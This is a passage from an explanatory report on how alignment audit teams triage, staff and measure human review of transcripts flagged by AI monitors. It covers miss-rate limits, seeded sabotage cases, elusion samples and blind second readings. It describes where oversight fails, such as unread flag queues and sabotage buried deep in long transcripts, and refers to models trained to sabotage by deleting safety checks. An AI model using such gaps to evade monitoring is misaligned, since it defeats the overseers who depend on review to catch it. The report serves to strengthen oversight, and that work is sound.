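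*Grouping duplicates* reduces the work without dropping any problem the team has recognised. Google aims for about one alert per incident. It also suggests fixing a cause when that would take less time than handling its alerts. If the fix takes 120 hours and each alert takes four, the fix saves time once it prevents more than 30 alerts. For transcript flags that take 10 minutes each, it would need to prevent more than 720. Security centres have found that grouping can hide details, so reviewers should open several flags from a large group, including the ones least like the others.

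A *reserved random share* sends reviewers some flags from below the cut-off, so that the team can check its ranking. Lykouris and Weng's software similarly sends some posts to people mainly to learn from their answers. It moves these posts to the front of the queue, but allows only one in the queue at a time so that they don't take up too much of the reviewers' time. Reviewers miss little by reading the random share, because it displaces only the lowest-ranked flags they would otherwise have read. It still takes some of their time, though. US smear laboratories must recheck a tenth of their cases, and they account for this time by counting the slides towards the reader's daily limit.

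An audit team could divide its random readings unevenly, taking more flags for behaviours where its AI reviewer has proved unreliable, as long as the choice within each behaviour is random. In the simulations of *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), a method that adapted how it divided human labels among 100 questions needed 18% to 23% fewer labels than an even split to reach the same accuracy.

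With several reviewers, the team also has to decide who reads what. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) studies this problem for suspected bank fraud, where accepting a fraudulent application and rejecting an honest one have different costs, and each expert can review a limited number of cases. In an alignment audit, the reviewer who is best at judging transcripts for sabotage shouldn't spend the day checking for flattery, even if that reviewer is also the best at judging flattery.

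### Letting staffing define risk

Limiting flags to the number reviewers can read lets hiring decisions determine how much risk a company accepts. If its two reviewers can read only 36 flags, nobody reads the 37th, whatever problem it might describe. The company could even lower its count of confirmed problems by not replacing a reviewer who leaves.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Reading all 100,000 at 10 minutes each would take about 560 people with 30 productive hours a week. Some filtering is unavoidable, but the company still needs a reason for choosing 50 other than the size of its team.

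The best reply is to reverse the order of the decisions, so that the company first sets the share of real cases it is willing to miss and then hires enough reviewers to meet that limit. Suppose it decides that the hypothetical audit may miss at most 40% of real cases. The strict screen can't meet this limit with any number of reviewers, because its effective recall is at most 56%. With the loose screen, reviewers have to read 75 of the 95 real cases it flags in order to confirm 60. If the strict screen's flags come first in the ranking and the rest are in random order, that takes about 2,900 readings, or 480 hours. The team has 200 hours, so it knows that it needs more than twice as many, a better ranking or a later release date. If the company had chosen a limit of 20%, hiring would not have been enough, because the loose screen and the reviewers' errors together miss 24% of real cases even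 when reviewers read every flag.

The limit on flags has to cover the whole pipeline. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not what share of those flags get past the later filters to a person. It recommends that companies publish that share and the share of these attacks that reviewers then escalate.

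If the company can't hire enough reviewers, it can slow the work that produces the flags. Two reviewers who are busy 85% of the time can handle about 31 flags a day, so agents that generate 50 a day would have to do nearly 40% less work. Reviewing all 50 would take four reviewers, because three would be busy 93% of the time.

Software companies already accept this kind of limit. At Google, a service has an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure per quarter. If the service uses too much of it, the developers may have to stop releasing new features until the service is stable. In extreme cases the on-call engineers can "give back the pager", so that the developers, who can fix the noisy service, have to answer its alerts until it improves. Anthropic also paused its evaluations in 2026, but it did so because of the break-ins, not because it had reached a limit agreed in advance.

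The reply has weaknesses. Managers who know how many reviewers they have can choose a tolerated miss rate to match, so staffing would still determine the rate. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should therefore set it, before anyone calculates how much reviewer time it requires. Competition also makes it hard for companies to slow down, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that long review times may push them to let AI agents handle flags themselves. And a limit on misses is of little use if the team can't estimate what it misses, which is hardest for the rare behaviours that matter most. Even so, a company that has written down "we accept missing 40% of these" has to defend that number, which it wouldn't have to do if the number simply followed from how many reviewers it employed.

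### A procedure

1. List the behaviours the audit is looking for, and set the largest share of real cases it may miss for each. Do this before discussing staff.
2. Time several dozen reviews of each kind, including the follow-up work. Plan to fill about 80% of reviewers' productive hours and keep the rest for bursts.
3. If flags can wait in storage, set the screen loose and keep every flag with its score. If each flag interrupts someone or stops a task, set it strict. Check that the scores are fine enough to separate the flags near the top.
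4. Group flags that share a cause, keep the originals, and read several from each large group.
5. Put the most serious behaviours in a tier where someone reads every flag by a deadline. Check that this tier would have fitted into the worst day of the past month.
6. Rank the remaining flags by probability × value ÷ minutes, and read down the list until the day's hours run out.
7. Reserve about a tenth of the readings for random flags below the cut-off.
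8. Run each new detection rule silently for a week and forecast how many readings it will need before adding it to the queue.
9. Record how many flags arrive, how many people read, how long the oldest urgent flag has waited, and the date of every change to a threshold.
10. Estimate the miss rate for the whole pipeline and compare it with the limit from step 1. If it is too high, find the stage that loses the most cases and improve it, adding reviewers only if that stage is review.
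11. Agree in advance on the miss rate or delay at which the company will slow or stop the work being audited, and on who has the authority to order it.

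## How to measure what review achieves

Once a team has agreed how many real cases it may miss, it needs to find out how many it does miss. Most teams already have a figure for flags closed per hour, but it doesn't measure missed cases and can lead reviewers to miss more.

### Flags closed per hour

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag closes twice as many an hour as one who spends ten. But if hurrying cuts recall from 80% to 30%, the faster reviewer confirms a quarter fewer real cases an hour. Real cases dismissed in error are also harder to recover than unread ones, because they have left the queue.

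In Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that counting closed tickets or timing how long they take gives analysts a reason to mark alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. Such metrics can also lead analysts to choose worse detections. *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022), from the security company Rapid7, describes analysts who could accept or reject new detections. To triage quickly, they accepted detections that were easy to dismiss and rejected slower ones that were more often real.

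Counting flags also rewards anyone who splits one problem into many. A training environment with a faulty scoring rule might produce 500 flags, and a reviewer who understood the first could report 500 confirmed cases. *Escaping Dante's SOC Inferno*, from another security vendor, Exabeam, describes an analyst who raised her figures by repeatedly closing the same incident, which came from alerts about an executive badging into the building. These vendors' anecdotes show how the count goes wrong but not how often.

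According to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, Chismon recommends that security centres report only how quickly they detect and respond to attacks. Since real attacks should rarely get in, he suggests testing this with simulated ones. Managers can still track ticket counts, but he would not report them to outsiders, and arguably not to the analysts either. Speed alone is not enough for an alignment audit, which often searches old material and mainly needs a measure of what it missed. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* recommends reading every measure alongside a related one, because any single figure can look good for a bad reason.

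### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct confirmed problems per reviewer hour | distinct problems confirmed ÷ all reviewer hours | falls when models behave better |
| Effective recall | estimated share of all real cases that the pipeline confirms | very uncertain when real cases are rare |
| Time from event to first review | start of review − time of event; give the median and the slowest tenth | leaves out flags nobody has opened |
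| Age of the oldest unreviewed serious flag | now − time the screen raised it | depends on the screen's severity rating |
| Share of dismissals overturned | dismissals overturned ÷ dismissals read a second time | depends on the second reader |
| Time to repair | time the fix passes a check − time of confirmation | leaves out unfinished repairs |

For the first measure, two flags can count as one problem if a single fix would remove both. The hours should include follow-up work and any time spent on samples. The figure is useful for comparing ways of working on similar material, but it is a poor target because reviewers could raise it by pursuing only easy problems.

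Both measures of delay are needed, because a team that reads each day's new flags first, and never gets to the older ones, can report a typical wait of a few hours while serious flags sit unread for months. Measuring delay from the event rather than the flag also counts the time before screening. The January break-in that Anthropic's staff found in August would count as a delay of about seven months, however quickly someone then opened the transcript.

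Effective recall is the hardest of the six to measure, because nobody has a list of the cases that everyone missed. There are four main ways to estimate what an audit missed, and each misses something different.

### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a known real case planted in the stream. If the audit team plants 100 before the screen and reviewers confirm 56, effective recall on cases of that kind is about 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 65%. Seeds planted directly in the review queue test only the reviewers.

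Many airports do this with *threat image projection*. While a security officer checks X-ray images of cabin bags, the system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of them. When the officer sees something suspicious, they press a button and learn at once whether the system had added a threat. If it had, the officer checks the bag's image again with the added threat removed.

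In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose hit rate on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But officers caught a smaller share of the real items, 79%, than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn that an officer who catches 90% of projected threats will probably not catch 90% of real ones. Seeds are more reliable for comparing people or periods than for estimating an absolute hit rate.

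Comparing individual reviewers takes many seeds. The researchers calculated *reliability*, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough, which is acceptable as a first indication. Decisions about a person's job call for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A transcript reviewer who reads 18 flags a day, 3% of them seeded, would need about 185 working days to see 100 seeds. An audit team can pool its reviewers' results, but it shouldn't rank the reviewers on a few weeks of seeds.

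Pooled results can also show when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, cites a study of projected images in which hit rates began to fall after ten minutes of heavy work and fell faster as the shift went on.

The main danger is that seeds are unlike real cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 projected images to 83 officers. A threat was easier to spot if it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. About one image in six had this fault, which raised the overall hit rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered much more, because the hit rate was about ten points lower when the researchers left out images of uncluttered baggage. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered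 bag.

Audit seeds from a model trained to commit sabotage may have odd phrasing that gives them away. A team can check for this by asking reviewers to guess which transcripts are seeds. If the airport results are a guide, seeds that are too easy to spot will be a bigger problem. A reviewer is more likely to notice a deleted safety check in a 20-step transcript than at step 1,900 of a 2,000-step one, so the team should plant misbehaviour in long, messy transcripts of ordinary work.

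Seeds also become less useful with reuse, because reviewers may learn to recognise them. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had improved or had come to recognise the images. An audit team has to keep replacing its seeds, and even new ones test only for misbehaviour that somebody has already imagined. Reviewers should record a verdict before they can learn whether a case is a seed. Otherwise they may mistake a real act of sabotage for a seed.

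### Elusion samples

An *elusion sample* is a random sample of unflagged items, which people read to estimate what the screen missed. The estimate doesn't depend on anyone's skill at inventing cases. Lawyers use elusion samples in lawsuits, where each side must hand over relevant documents from collections too large to read.

Philip Favro, a court-appointed special master, ruled on a dispute about one such sample in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023). A company in a patent case had searched its email and handed over 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents left over and found two more relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The leftover pile later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant, ten times as many as the company had handed over. Because the sample contained only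 two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

A further search, built around two people's names, found 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro thought this raised questions about the sample's reliability, but a random sample of that size would contain, on average, only about 0.1 of any 28 given documents. Targeted searches are better than random samples for finding missed documents, though random samples are good for estimating how many there are.

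An alignment audit faces harder numbers, because its sample will probably contain no real cases at all. If the share of real cases among unflagged items is *p*, the chance that 3,000 random items include none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so a clean sample gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. For other sample sizes, a good approximation is:

upper bound when the sample contains no cases ≈ 3 ÷ number of items sampled

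The loose screen in the hypothetical audit leaves about 990,000 transcripts unflagged. If a sample of 3,000 of them contained no real cases, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 990, could still be real cases. The screen flagged 95 real cases, so the team could conclude only that its recall is at least 9%, even though it actually misses just five cases. Reading the sample would take 500 hours, more than twice the audit's whole budget. To rule out even ten missed cases with the same confidence, people would have to read about 256,000 transcripts, which would take nearly 43,000 hours.

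Wide limits on the number of missed cases matter less when real cases are common. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, gives an example in which lawyers might have missed anywhere from 60 to 810 relevant documents. Because they had found about 4,000, their recall was still between 83% and 99%. An audit for flattery or minor cheating could get similarly useful results. For sabotage, an elusion sample can show that a screen is missing a whole common category, but it can't show that the screen misses few cases.

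An audit team would learn more by sampling the flags nobody read. After 200 hours with the loose screen, reviewers have confirmed about nine cases and left 8,894 flags unread, of which about 84 are real. If the team sampled only unflagged transcripts and found nothing, it could report nine cases found, none missed and a recall of 100%, even though its effective recall is 9%. A random sample of 300 unread flags would take 50 hours to review, contain about three real cases on average, and have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

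### Second readings of dismissed flags

Elusion samples also miss cases that reviewers opened and wrongly dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
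| Dismissed by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the unread pile assumes every verdict was right and calculates a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Douglas Forrest, who devised the example, advises plaintiffs, and they benefit from stricter checks. But courts in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices have also required samples of all three piles.

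Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave that found a similar gap on real documents. In it, 24 reviewers and a ranking program searched 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. The usual elusion sample contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified them, and this put recall at 64%. The elusion sample could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had dismissed. Similarly, a sample of unflagged training environments would not have shown Anthropic that its reviewers were dismissing correct flags.

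To find such errors, an audit team can have someone read a random sample of dismissed flags again:

real cases dismissed ≈ share of dismissals overturned × number of flags dismissed

Reviewers can miss a large share of the real cases they read even when few of their dismissals are wrong. With the strict screen, they dismiss about 1,004 flags, 14 of them real. A perfect second reader would overturn only 1.4% of these dismissals, but those 14 cases are a fifth of all the real ones that reviewers read. A sample of 100 dismissals would have about a one-in-four chance of containing none of them, so the team should combine results from several months or sample more heavily among flags for serious behaviour.

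The second reader should not know that the first one dismissed the flag. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues point out in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that people who read an elusion sample have an incentive to find few relevant documents, because each one lowers the recall they can report. Anyone checking their own team's dismissals has a similar incentive. Mixing old dismissals with new flags and seeds in the ordinary queue largely solves this problem.

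*TensorBound* (2026), a study of one type of fault in the software that runs AI models, combined several of these checks. Reviewers couldn't see the AI model's decisions or reasoning, or the other reviewer's verdict. They found four real faults among 600 reports that the first filter had excluded. From this, the researchers estimated that the filter had missed about 45 faults, compared with 264 that the study kept, which gives the filter a recall of about 85%. Reviewers also reversed 28 of 544 later proposals to remove a report. Faults were common enough for a sample of 600 to contain some, but an audit for sabotage can't expect that.

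Second readers make mistakes too. The expert in the Redgrave study first marked 73 documents as relevant, then accepted ten more after seeing the AI's reasoning. Cameron notes that nobody tested whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. So when two readers disagree about a flag, a third should decide from the transcript before seeing any AI argument.

### Overlap and agreement between reviewers

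If two people independently search the same material, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of how much both missed. Biologists developed the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

estimated total = (found by first reviewer × found by second reviewer) ÷ found by both

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 real cases, the second finds 30, and 20 of those cases are found by both. The second reviewer found half of the first one's cases, so the second reviewer's recall is probably about 50%, and 30 cases are about half of the total. The formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together, the reviewers found 50 different cases, so they missed about 10. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 because of chance.

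The method assumes that the reviewers find cases independently, meaning that one reviewer is no more likely to find a case the other found than a case the other missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the material contained another 40 cases that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60, even though the true total would be 100.

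Cases that are merely harder to spot have a similar effect. Suppose two reviewers each have an 80% chance of catching each of 50 obvious cases and a 10% chance of catching each of 50 subtle ones. Each reviewer finds about 45 cases, and about 32 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 62, so the team would think it had missed about five cases when it had missed more than 40.

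Software engineers have tried the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program or design. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared its estimates with data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were much too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) proposes a version that drops the assumption of independence. With two reviewers, it is safer to treat the simple estimate as a probable minimum. Two AI reviewers are especially unsuitable for this method because models often make the same mistakes.

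False confirmations instead raise the estimate. If five of each reviewer's cases were false alarms that the other had dismissed, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to about 44. The team should therefore adjudicate every finding before counting.

The same double readings also show how often reviewers agree, but the simple percentage can be very flattering when real cases are rare. If the two reviewers had each read 1,200 flags, they would have disagreed about only 30 and agreed on 97.5%. A better measure ignores the flags that both dismissed:

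agreement on real cases = 2 × confirmed by both ÷ (confirmed by first + confirmed by second)

Here it is 2 × 20 ÷ 70, or 57%. The team should calculate this figure before the reviewers discuss their verdicts, because discussion removes the disagreement the figure is meant to measure.

Measuring agreement between reviewers takes extra reading time. For *AgentHop* (2026), a set of 1,078 test questions for AI agents, seven auditors chose to check each question only once, so they had no agreement figure to report. In an Irish lawsuit involving over 300 million documents, Harbison and colleagues had only a sample read twice. Experienced barristers worked in pairs, and each also read 10% of their partner's documents. Simple agreement ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the category.

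These shared readings helped the team notice when reviewers' standards drifted apart. In one group of four working from the same written criteria, a barrister was still marking 97% of a batch as relevant when two colleagues at the same stage had fallen to 15% and 3%. This barrister had come to read the criteria much more broadly. But a pair can agree and still be wrong. Partners often agreed with each other more than with the solicitors who checked their work, perhaps because they had drifted in the same direction.

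### A reporting template

A low number of confirmed problems can mean that the models behaved well or that nobody read the flags. The template below has invented entries for two companies that each confirmed two problems in a month. Each review takes 10 minutes, and each company planted 50 seeds before the screen. The flag counts exclude seeds.

Chismon's objection to publishing ticket counts applies if managers turn the counts into targets. Outsiders still need the counts to work out what share of the flags people read, so companies should publish them but not reward reviewers for higher numbers. Someone who doesn't manage the reviewers should choose the seeds and samples. A company should also complete a separate page for each serious behaviour, since good results on flattery could hide poor ones on sabotage.

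| Report each month | Quiet system | Unread queue |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts produced, and share screened | 1,000,000; 99% | 1,000,000; 99% |
| Flags raised | 400 | 10,000 |
| Flags that software dismissed without a person reading them | 0 | 0 |
| Flags that people read | 400 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer hours used, out of those available | 141 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Distinct problems confirmed | 2 | 2 |
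| Distinct problems per reviewer hour | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Median time from event to first review | 1 day | 1 day |
| Age of the oldest unreviewed serious flag | none unreviewed | 74 days |
| Seeds confirmed, with 95% interval for effective recall | 40 of 50 (67–89%) | 3 of 50 (2–16%) |
| Real cases in a random sample of flags left unread | no flags left unread | 3 of 200 |
| Real cases in a random sample of unflagged transcripts, with 95% upper bound | 0 of 300 (1%) | 0 of 100 (3%) |
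| Dismissals overturned on blind second reading | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Median time to repair, and repairs still open | 6 days; 0 | 6 days; 0 |
| Dated changes to screens, filters, definitions or staff | none | one reviewer left on the 9th |
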